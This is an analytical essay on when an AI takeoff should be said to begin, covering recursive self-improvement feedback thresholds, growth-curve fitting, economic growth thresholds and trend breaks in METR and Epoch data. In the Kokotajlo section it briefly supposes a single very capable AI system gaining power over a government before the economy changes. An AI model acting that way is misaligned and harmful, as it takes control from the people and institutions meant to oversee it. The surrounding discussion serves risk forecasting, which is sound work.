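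OpenAI made a similar announcement in early September. In *Research acceleration*, it claimed that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities, so it is well short of an AI that builds its successor.

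Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If half of such tasks need help, an agent has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing ten in a row without any. This assumes that the tasks are independent and that agents can't recover without a person, so it may be too pessimistic, but building a frontier model involves far more than ten such tasks.

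*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on more open-ended work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the research in both case studies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results on one of the questions.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the result fits Greenblatt's observation that agents were much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research was worth doing. It is stronger evidence against parity than against adequacy, because agents that produce mostly poor research might still make some progress.

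In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's November report as evidence that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though she hadn't worked on the report or seen the redacted parts.

METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of how far Anthropic was from parity. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then removing the AIs would cut the speed to about 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of nearly 40%. The true loss is probably larger, because AI was already helping somewhat before progress sped up. On these figures, Anthropic would be at parity only if Claude alone could do research at more than 60% of the current speed. Nobody has published a test of what Claude could do without people.

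Progress at Anthropic had therefore roughly doubled in speed before any AI was known to have built a leading model by itself. Dating the takeoff from that event leaves out this acceleration.

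## Does it start when the feedback becomes self-sustaining?

AI companies kept hiring people and buying chips while their research sped up. If those inputs had stopped growing, the acceleration might have stopped too. One could therefore date the takeoff from the point where AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs stopped growing. That point depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next, not on how much of the research AI does.

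### The first nuclear reactor

In 2008 Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The team built the pile layer by layer, and each layer raised k a little because fewer neutrons escaped.

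In *Cascades Cycles Insight*, Yudkowsky points out that one more brick makes an enormous difference if it takes k from 0.9994 to 1.0006, because a chain of fissions dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. On the first successful run k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of more than 16,000-fold. Fermi had calculated this in advance and took precautions, but someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly surprised.

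The same arithmetic applies to any gain that helps to produce further gains. Suppose an improvement worth 1 point leads to another worth k points, which leads to another worth k² points, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The original point grows to a total of 2 points when k = 0.5, 10 when k = 0.9, and 100 when k = 0.99. At k = 1, every round adds another full point, so the total has no limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

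Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Recursion Magic*, describes a self-optimising compiler, much like Yampolskiy's, that is far below the threshold. Under assumptions Yudkowsky calls unrealistic, the compiler's total gain rises from 20% to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. Each increase is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

Giving a system control over its own improvement doesn't guarantee a high k. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could change its own rules, including the rules for changing rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having played a human. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat's help.

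Only gains that feed back into further improvement count towards k. Yudkowsky had guessed that computers give people a 10% advantage at various problems, including some that involve improving computers. In the comments, Robin Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he meant improvements people could reinvest in making better tools, and that office work didn't count.

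One commenter on *Cascades Cycles Insight* also questioned the comparison with Fermi, objecting that Fermi had a precise, testable physical model, whereas Yudkowsky had no model for quantifying his prediction. The reactor shows that a gradual build-up can lead to a sharp change in behaviour, but not that AI research has a k anywhere near 1.

### A threshold for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues set out a model of this kind in September 2026. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to train an AI model to the same level with half the computing power. Algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2.

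In the model, each link in the feedback loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If adding 1% more researchers speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways:

- They affect the next discovery directly. Old ideas can make new ones easier to find, but the easiest ideas may already be gone.
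- They make AI more capable for the same computing power, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms.

To get the strength of the loop through AI capabilities, one multiplies the elasticities of its two links. Adding the direct effect gives the total elasticity, and acceleration is self-sustaining if:

direct effect + (algorithms → capabilities) × (capabilities → new algorithms) > 1

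Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, so after a 1% improvement in algorithms, new improvements arrive 0.9% faster. Because they are added to algorithms that are already 1% better, percentage growth slows slightly. If each 1% of capability sped up discovery by 0.4% instead, the total would be 1.1 and percentage growth would rise.

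The threshold in AI research differs from the reactor's. When k is slightly above 1, a reactor's output grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. AI improves exponentially when it is exactly at its threshold, and above the threshold the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Below the threshold, a nuclear chain reaction dies out, but AI could keep improving indefinitely at a falling percentage rate.

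In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the direct effect isn't enough by itself. AI progress can become self-sustaining only if the loop through capabilities provides the rest. Neither full automation of research nor Bostrom's crossover guarantees that it will, since improvements may keep getting harder to find.

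### How close was AI in September 2026?

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
- **The response of research to AI capabilities** is how much more productive AI R&D becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number.
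- **The response of capabilities to algorithms** is about 6.5. This means that AI gains about 6.5 ECI points when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.

The threshold is 15% per point, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

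Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" on how much each point adds to productivity, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. They assumed that AI made engineers no faster at that time, because studies from around then didn't clearly show a speedup. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

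The 9% average is probably too high, because people's ratings of their own productivity tend to overstate how much AI speeds up research as a whole. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

Newer self-ratings leave the answer just as uncertain. Anthropic staff later reported being twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model. Compounding at 15% per point, that gain would take about 18 points. If the model scores at least 18 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average gain per point is still no higher than the 15% threshold. Opus 4.8 already scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

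The threshold may be wrong too. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages. With that figure and the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which would put AI above it. But the threshold should be higher if research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

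Spending data offer another way to estimate the effect of each point. In a simple version of the model, the effect equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by how much a point of capability is worth compared with running more copies. Older data put that relative worth between 0.15 and 0.3, so running AI would have to take up at least half of R&D spending for the effect to reach the 15% threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, which supports their view that AI was below the threshold.

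In a note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The ratio 9/15, or 0.6, is roughly the product of the three numbers above, which describes how growth rates respond to one another. It isn't k, so we can't put it into 1/(1 − k) and conclude that every gain in AI now leads to 2.5 times as much in total. If the product is 0.6 and outside inputs stop growing, AI continues to improve beyond 2.5 times the original gain, but at a falling percentage rate.

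### A closer call

An October 2026 calibration in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) came out much closer to the threshold. The paper splits AI progress into the share of research tasks AI can do and how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for the feedback to sustain itself. If AI needs less and less computing power for its existing tasks but can't learn new ones, the research has to wait for people to do the rest. If it learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips across more work.

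For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1. To estimate how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, he uses METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. If long tasks become rarer in the way he assumes, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

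The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, which range from 0.83, using data from computer chess, to 1.89 for language models. When he drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are very noisy. The model also leaves out that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments could hold back progress.

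This is consistent with the September result. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough, whereas Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if recent trends continued. That could be true even if the acceleration hasn't started. His result therefore helps us judge whether a takeoff is plausible, but not when it would start.

### Generation time

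A high k doesn't necessarily mean fast growth. At k = 1.0006, a chain reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If each cycle of an AI feedback loop took six months, doubling at the same k would take almost 580 years. Even at k = 1.1, it would take more than three and a half years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time and argues that models of AI progress have neglected it. A better training method, for example, helps with further research only after a company has used it to train a model. Many models of AI progress instead treat feedback as continuous, as though every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In the usual version of these models, any growth faster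 than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date.

If each generation takes at least a month, at most 12 can fit in a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth could be far faster than exponential and still never reach a mathematical singularity.

To reach a singularity, AI has to go through infinitely many generations in a finite time. This is possible if each generation takes half as long as the last, because the times then add up to a finite total.

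The generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total length of all the generations is finite, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. If the generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the generation time shrinks towards zero but the total still grows without limit.

The improvements also have to add up without limit, but they don't have to get bigger, so one point per generation is enough. Even very large improvements can't make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly, but modest ones are enough if it shrinks quickly.

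Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can redesign the software that controls it in seconds, but that is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains would probably soon run out. He therefore considers a sequence like this one plausible:

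0. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
1. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time can't fall any further. Research is fully automated, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
3. AI approaches some limit and its progress levels off.

For example, suppose each generation is 25% better than the last and the generation time falls from a year to a month. AI's rate of improvement would rise from 25% a year to almost fifteenfold a year. It would continue at that rate until it approached a limit.

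In this sequence, the self-sustaining acceleration happens in phase 1. By phase 2, progress is at its fastest but no longer speeding up. Someone in phase 2 who checked only whether growth was still accelerating would conclude that no takeoff was under way.

### Can a measurement show that growth will explode?

Ord argues that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a mathematical singularity without strong assumptions about what happens next. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the feedback at every later level of capability. An elasticity of 1.2 could fall below 1 as ideas become harder to find, and an elasticity of 0.8 could rise above 1 once AI learns to do a task that had been holding research back.

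Even accelerating improvement can be misleading. Suppose an AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the usual models this would point to a singularity, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would still be finite at every date. Small differences near the threshold also matter a great deal, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect them.

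Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests also looking at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time could fall. Governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

Dating a takeoff from this threshold only requires measuring whether the feedback is self-sustaining now, and his argument doesn't rule that out. It does mean that an acceleration could begin when the threshold is crossed and later fizzle out.

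### Crossing the threshold more than once

Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress might speed up at first, but AI could at most halve the total computing power needed. Similarly, if a program uses a chip at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

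Gains ran out in this way in a METR experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, and better agents or a different task might give a different result.

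AI research could also cross the threshold repeatedly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number that rises when AI contributes more to research and falls when further progress becomes harder. After passing 1, the number can drop back below it as research uses up the ideas within its current approach. If researchers discover a new approach, the number can rise above 1 again. Someone who dates a takeoff from this threshold would have to say which crossing counts, or accept that there can be several takeoffs.

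One of Burtsev's scenarios shows how easy it would be to miss a crossing. The reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before AI reaches human-level general intelligence. There is no obvious takeoff, but human-level AI arrives after about 13 years instead of 24. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so these times aren't forecasts.

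The answer also depends on what one includes in the loop. Several companies could each be below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it, because they learn from one another's discoveries. Similarly, if better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, those chips are an outside input to the research but part of the feedback for the company. An acceleration that depends on them is self-sustaining only if one counts the company's finances as part of the loop.

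### Is it a good place to start?

The main advantage of dating the takeoff from this threshold is that it avoids mistaking a speedup caused by spending for one caused by AI improving itself. A company can speed up its research by hiring more people or buying more chips, but in Burtsev's simplest model neither brings it any closer to the threshold.

But it is very hard to observe. The direct test would be to stop adding staff and computing power and see whether progress still accelerated. No company competing for the lead is likely to do that. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but this finding doesn't show what would have happened if staff and computing power had stopped growing.

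A more practical approach is to measure each part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to test how much a more capable model improves research productivity. A company could give some teams a new model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. The company might still struggle to detect a 15% difference, because research projects vary so much. It would also need better data on algorithmic efficiency, which Tadepalli found to be the largest source of uncertainty in his results.

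Progress can also become dangerously fast without crossing the threshold. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster but doesn't change the shape of the growth curve. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier pace, leaving very little time for safety research or new laws to keep up. If a takeoff starts only when the feedback becomes self-sustaining, this could go on for years without counting as a takeoff.

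## Can the start be read off a growth curve?

Dating the start of a takeoff from an upward bend in a chart of AI progress or the world economy would be simpler than looking for feedback, but the bend's position can depend on where the chart ends. Many such charts do seem to have a bend, but an exponential, the most familiar kind of growth curve, seems to bend just before the end of the chart, wherever that is.

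### Where does an exponential bend?

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that it reaches about 1,000 after 10 years and about a million after 20. On a chart whose vertical axis goes up to a million, the line seems to lie flat until about year 17 and then shoot up. If the axis stops at 1,000, the same line seems to turn at about year 7 and leaves the top of the chart in year 10. Both times the turn appears when the line is about an eighth of the way up, three doublings from the top.

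Defining the bend exactly doesn't help. If growth takes off when the quantity first rises by one unit a year, the date depends on the unit. For a company whose revenue doubles every year, counting in cents instead of dollars moves the date 6.6 years earlier. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same height, the company's revenue is a straight line with no bend.

The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint on his blog, The Technium, about Kurzweil's charts. If something is growing exponentially, he wrote, the point where it appears to rise to infinity will always be "just about now". This is because people usually scale the vertical axis to fit the latest value, so the steep part falls at the end of the chart, which is today. One of Kurzweil's charts also used a logarithmic scale for time, counted backwards from the present, which gives the nine years from 10 years ago to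 last year as much room as the 90 years before them.

Kurzweil, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that nobody can validly extend a chart of that kind up to the present, but pointed out that a smooth curve can have consequences that aren't smooth. A computer network that grows from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million follows the same curve as it did when it was small, but it changes the world far more. This is a fair reply, since water heated at a steady rate still boils at a particular temperature. But anyone who dates a takeoff by the level a curve has reached needs evidence from outside the curve to explain what happens at that level.

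### A hyperbola has an end but no beginning

Some growth is faster than exponential. The simplest example is the hyperbola x = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T. With s years left, x is 1/s, and a year earlier it was 1/(s + 1), so it has grown by a fraction 1/s over the year. That annual growth is 2% with 50 years left, 20% with 5 years left, and 30% with about 3.3 years left.

These growth rates don't depend on the units or scale used, so T is a real property of the curve, unlike the bend in an exponential. But the growth rate rises smoothly along the whole curve, so there is no date when the acceleration began. Someone who counts from 2% growth puts the start 45 years earlier than someone who counts from 20%.

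Ord describes the usual family of growth models with one equation, in which A is the quantity that grows and k is a constant:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is ½, it is quadratic, which is slower. If r is greater than 1, the curve becomes infinite at a finite date, as with the hyperbola above, where r is 2.

Other curves lie in between. If A grows at a rate of k × A × log(A), it eventually outruns every exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord notes that Kurzweil thought this version more plausible because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. A real acceleration might therefore have no definite start or end.

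Early on, it is also very hard to tell a hyperbola from an exponential. Suppose someone has ten years of data from a hyperbola, starting 100 years before T, and draws an exponential through the first and last points. Halfway between those points, the two curves differ by only about 0.14%, which is much less than the error in economic statistics. If the ten years start 12 years before T instead, the exponential is 43% too high at the halfway point. So the data can reveal a hyperbola, but mostly when T is close.

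Even a very good fit doesn't mean that T will arrive because, as Ord notes, a limit too weak to notice at first may come to dominate. Something like this has already happened to world output.

### World output

*Hyperbolic growth*, a post on Christiano's blog, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The doublings took about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took longer, whereas someone who fitted a hyperbola in 1975 would have expected the next doubling to take less than 15 years.

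Whether growth appears to be accelerating depends on how much of the record one includes. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) compares the last 10,000 years with the last 150. In the long record, growth in world output passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so a naive extrapolation takes growth to 30% within a few decades. A curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to the long record reaches infinity by 2047. In the short record, output per person in the United States has grown steadily at about 2% a year.

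Roodman's chart spaces the years 1250, 1650, 1850, 1950 and 2000 equally, so that each step halves the time left until 2050. On this axis, world output lies close to a straight line. But anyone drawing such an axis has to choose the end date first, so a reader can't discover that date from the chart.

Davidson chooses between the two records by asking what drives growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. This loop broke in about 1880, because people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they became richer. If AI systems could do the work of people, more output would pay for more AI systems and the loop could resume. Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain. For the near future, he would put more weight on the short record, since its data are newer and better. Someone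 who thinks AI can't replace people in this loop has little reason to use the long record.

### Thresholds of 20% and 30%

Economists who want a date therefore pick a growth rate to mark it. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Davidson defines explosive growth as the world economy growing more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

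Neither threshold marks a change in how the economy works. How much the choice between them matters depends on the path of growth. On the hyperbola above, the growth rate passes the two thresholds less than two years apart. If it instead rose by one percentage point a year, it would pass them ten years apart.

A recovery can also count as a takeoff under a simple threshold. If a disaster cut world output by a quarter and it recovered fully the next year, growth that year would be 33%. A definition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which Cunningham includes in his collection, avoids this by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year.

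Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, also looked for signs that would appear before growth reached 20%. In his model, companies produce things with labour and with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves very quickly. The outcome depends on how easily information capital can replace labour. If replacement is easy, companies spend a growing share of their money on information capital as it gets cheaper, and the economy grows faster and faster. If it is hard, a growing share goes to labour, which holds the economy back however good computers become. In one simulation, where replacement is fairly easy and capital becomes 10% more productive every year, growth becomes extremely high after about 70 years.

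He then checked seven predictions against American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2014. Five failed. Productivity growth, for example, had averaged 1.3% a year since 1949 and had drifted slightly downwards. The other two held, as capital's share of national income had risen and information capital made up more of the capital stock. Intellectual property, including software, grew from 4.6% of that stock in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012, but computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5%.

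In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At its rate of increase since 2000, capital's share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. A straight line can't represent the acceleration that the model predicts, so if the model is right, the date could be much too late. The data also predate today's AI systems, so they provide little evidence about 2026.

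Nordhaus's method is more useful than his results. Capital's share of income could start to rise decades before growth reaches 20%. He warns that faster productivity growth by itself is a poor sign of a singularity, because it could have other causes. A growing share of information capital is a more specific sign.

He also considered whether official statistics could miss a takeoff because they count free online services as worth nothing. By his rough estimate, personal internet use was worth about 0.7% of American output in 2015. Leaving it out lowered measured growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year from 1995, far too little to hide a takeoff.

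### Four years before one

Christiano's test compares two periods of growth instead of setting a threshold. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. It is fast if the one-year doubling starts first.

The hyperbola doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so its four-year doubling runs from 8 to 4 years before T, and its one-year doubling from 2 to 1 years before T. The first ends two years before the second begins, so this counts as a slow takeoff, even though x approaches infinity as time approaches T. The table applies the test and the two thresholds to the same curve.

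| Years before T | Growth over the past year | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3% | Growth is about as fast as world output grows now |
| 8 | 12.5% | The four-year doubling begins |
| 5 | 20% | Growth reaches Nordhaus's threshold |
| 4 | 25% | The four-year doubling ends |
| 3.3 | 30% | Growth reaches Davidson's threshold |
| 2 | 50% | The one-year doubling begins |
| 1 | 100% | The one-year doubling ends |

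A hyperbolic takeoff can be fast in Christiano's sense without any jump in the curve. If x is 1 divided by the cube root of T − t, the curve is just as smooth, but more of the growth comes at the very end. The four-year doubling then runs from about 4.6 to 0.6 years before T. The takeoff counts as fast because the one-year doubling starts 1.1 years before T, when the four-year doubling is still under way.

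AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same comparison to the past, looking for times when the world economy doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only clear case was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. There was probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records are very sparse. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was slow, and a fast AI takeoff would be the first fast doubling in about 5,000 years.

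Christiano's test sorts takeoffs into two kinds but doesn't date their start. If the economy kept growing at 3% a year, neither doubling would ever happen, and there would be nothing to classify. One could date the start from the beginning of the four-year doubling, but nobody could be sure it was a four-year doubling until it was nearly over, which on the hyperbola is about four years before T.

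### Can output react too late?

Smooth progress in AI can also produce a very sudden change in output. A reply under the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case where AI can do everything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 200% to 400%. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100%, so the total nearly doubled, and a little growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow by Christiano's test.

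If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 12.5% to 125% of human output. Before that year, AI had raised total output by only 12.5%. Someone watching the economy would see several ordinary years and then a doubling, although AI output had grown at a constant rate throughout. The jump in total output would come years after AI's growth began.

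Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, makes a more general objection. He argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters most. More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but he sees no particular reason for them to arrive together. He compares using economic output to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

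He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. Transforming the economy might require AI that is cheaper than human workers, plus years of building factories and competing with established companies. Gaining power over a government might take only one very capable system, even if it cost $1 million a day to run. Rival powers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so it never reached the wider economy.

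Kokotajlo uses European colonial expansion as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear whose culture would dominate the world. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying much on such analogies. He also accepts that output growth could speed up years before the point of no return, in which case it would be a good warning.

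In his view, output is only loosely connected to the danger and could mislead in either direction. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the start of a takeoff to decide when governments should act, but much less of one for an economist who wants to know when AI began to change living standards.

### When did the Industrial Revolution take off?

The Industrial Revolution is a useful test of whether a growth curve can show a start, because historians have had far longer to study it than AI. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economic historian W. W. Rostow placed Britain's "take-off" between 1783 and 1802. He argued that during a take-off, over about two decades, a country raises its investment from around 5% of national income to more than 10%, a few leading industries grow very quickly, and growth becomes self-sustaining. In Britain the leading industry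 was cotton.

Later estimates made the change look much more gradual. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had put British growth at about 2.1% a year between 1780 and 1801. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts reduced this to about 1.3%, and the figure for the next three decades from about 3.1% to 2%. Knick Harley independently found slower growth in industry. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they were a small part of the economy at first, and earlier estimates had given them too much weight. In the revised figures, growth rises slowly over several decades, with no sharp change in 1783.

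Something important may still have happened in the 1780s. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that national averages can hide a fundamental change in particular industries and regions. A plot of cotton shows a sudden start, but national output rises gently. Kokotajlo's date for world output, 1850, is almost 70 years later than Rostow's.

Crafts and Harley were also revising figures for events nearly two centuries old. Economists will have much better data on an AI takeoff, but they may face a similar problem in deciding how much weight to give each industry. An industry that grows explosively from a small base hardly changes total output at first, and early estimates of overall growth depend heavily on how large a share statisticians give it.

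### Breaks in the AI record

A takeoff should show up in measures of AI sooner than in measures of the economy. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8.

METR measures time horizons, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a different doubling time for each choice of first year.

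| Data since | Doubling time | Equivalent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of one doubling, so the correction is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

These three figures are better evidence than a chart that seems to bend. They would be about the same if time horizons had followed a single exponential since 2019. The growth rate seems to have risen, but it is harder to say when.

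Suppose a score rises by 6 points in one year, then by 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 in the years after. The yearly gain grows by two points each time, so no year stands out. But if an analyst splits the record after the second year, the average yearly gain is 86% higher after the split than before it. Splitting after the third year gives 75%, and after the fourth, 67%. Each split looks like a break, so an analyst who tries them all and reports the largest difference has not shown that the trend changed then. Statisticians therefore use stricter tests when they have used the data to choose the date.

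The choice of window can also hide a break. If Epoch's two rates are right, someone who began plotting the index in May 2024 would see a fairly straight line rising 15 points a year, with no visible start. METR's figures have a related problem because their windows overlap. The figure for data since 2019 includes the recent models too, so it mixes slow early growth with fast recent growth. It also depends heavily on a handful of models from before 2023. The doubling time would fall as the window gets shorter whether growth broke once in early 2024 or accelerated gradually over several years, so we can't tell from three averages which happened.

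The size of the break also depends on the scale. Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a person, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but points on Epoch's index have no such natural unit. Spacing the points at the top of the index further apart would make progress across the same models appear to speed up more, while spacing them closer together could shrink or remove the break. METR's series also shows faster recent growth, which makes it less likely that Epoch's scale alone produced the break, though the two groups test many of the same models.

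April 2024 is not the only candidate. METR's estimate for Anthropic puts a similar change in pace in October 2025, 18 months later. One of these could be the start of a takeoff, both could be steps in a longer acceleration, or progress could slow again and make both look like temporary spurts. A few more years of data would help to decide between these possibilities, because a break near the end of a series is hard to judge with so few points after it.

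Even if everyone agreed that a curve had a break, we couldn't tell from the curve what caused it. Suppose one company doubles its computing power and its models start to improve faster. At a second company, AI tools make the researchers more productive, and its models' improvement speeds up by the same amount. The two charts are identical, but only the second company has the kind of feedback Good described. The break in Epoch's index could come from reasoning models, larger budgets, AI help with research, or some mixture of these.

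The date of Epoch's break narrows the possible causes only a little. OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later, in September 2024. Reasoning models could still be the cause, since a fitted date can easily be wrong by several months. For the same reason, it's hard to rule out anything else that changed in 2024.

METR relied on internal data when it attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Nobody could have worked that out from the benchmark scores.

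## How does the choice change a forecast?

The end date of a takeoff is its start date plus its duration:

end = start + duration

People usually state "timelines" as a date and "takeoff speed" as a duration. If two people expect superintelligence in the same month, the one who starts counting earlier will forecast a longer takeoff. They can therefore disagree about when the takeoff starts and how fast it is, even if they agree about what will happen each year.

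### Two forecasts of the same events

Suppose that in January 2026 AI makes AI research 10% faster, so uplift is 1.1, and that the gain doubles every six months. After t months:

uplift = 1 + 0.1 × 2^(t/6)

Uplift reaches 2 after about 20 months, in September 2027, and 10 after about 39 months, in April 2029.

Ana and Ben forecast the same AI-driven increase in research speed for every month, but they start counting the takeoff at different points. Ana counts from when AI has made research 10% faster to when it has made it ten times as fast, so she says the takeoff began in January 2026 and will last 39 months. Ben uses the same endpoint but starts when AI has doubled the speed of research, so he says the takeoff will begin in September 2027 and last 19 months. His takeoff sounds about twice as fast as Ana's because he starts counting 20 months later.

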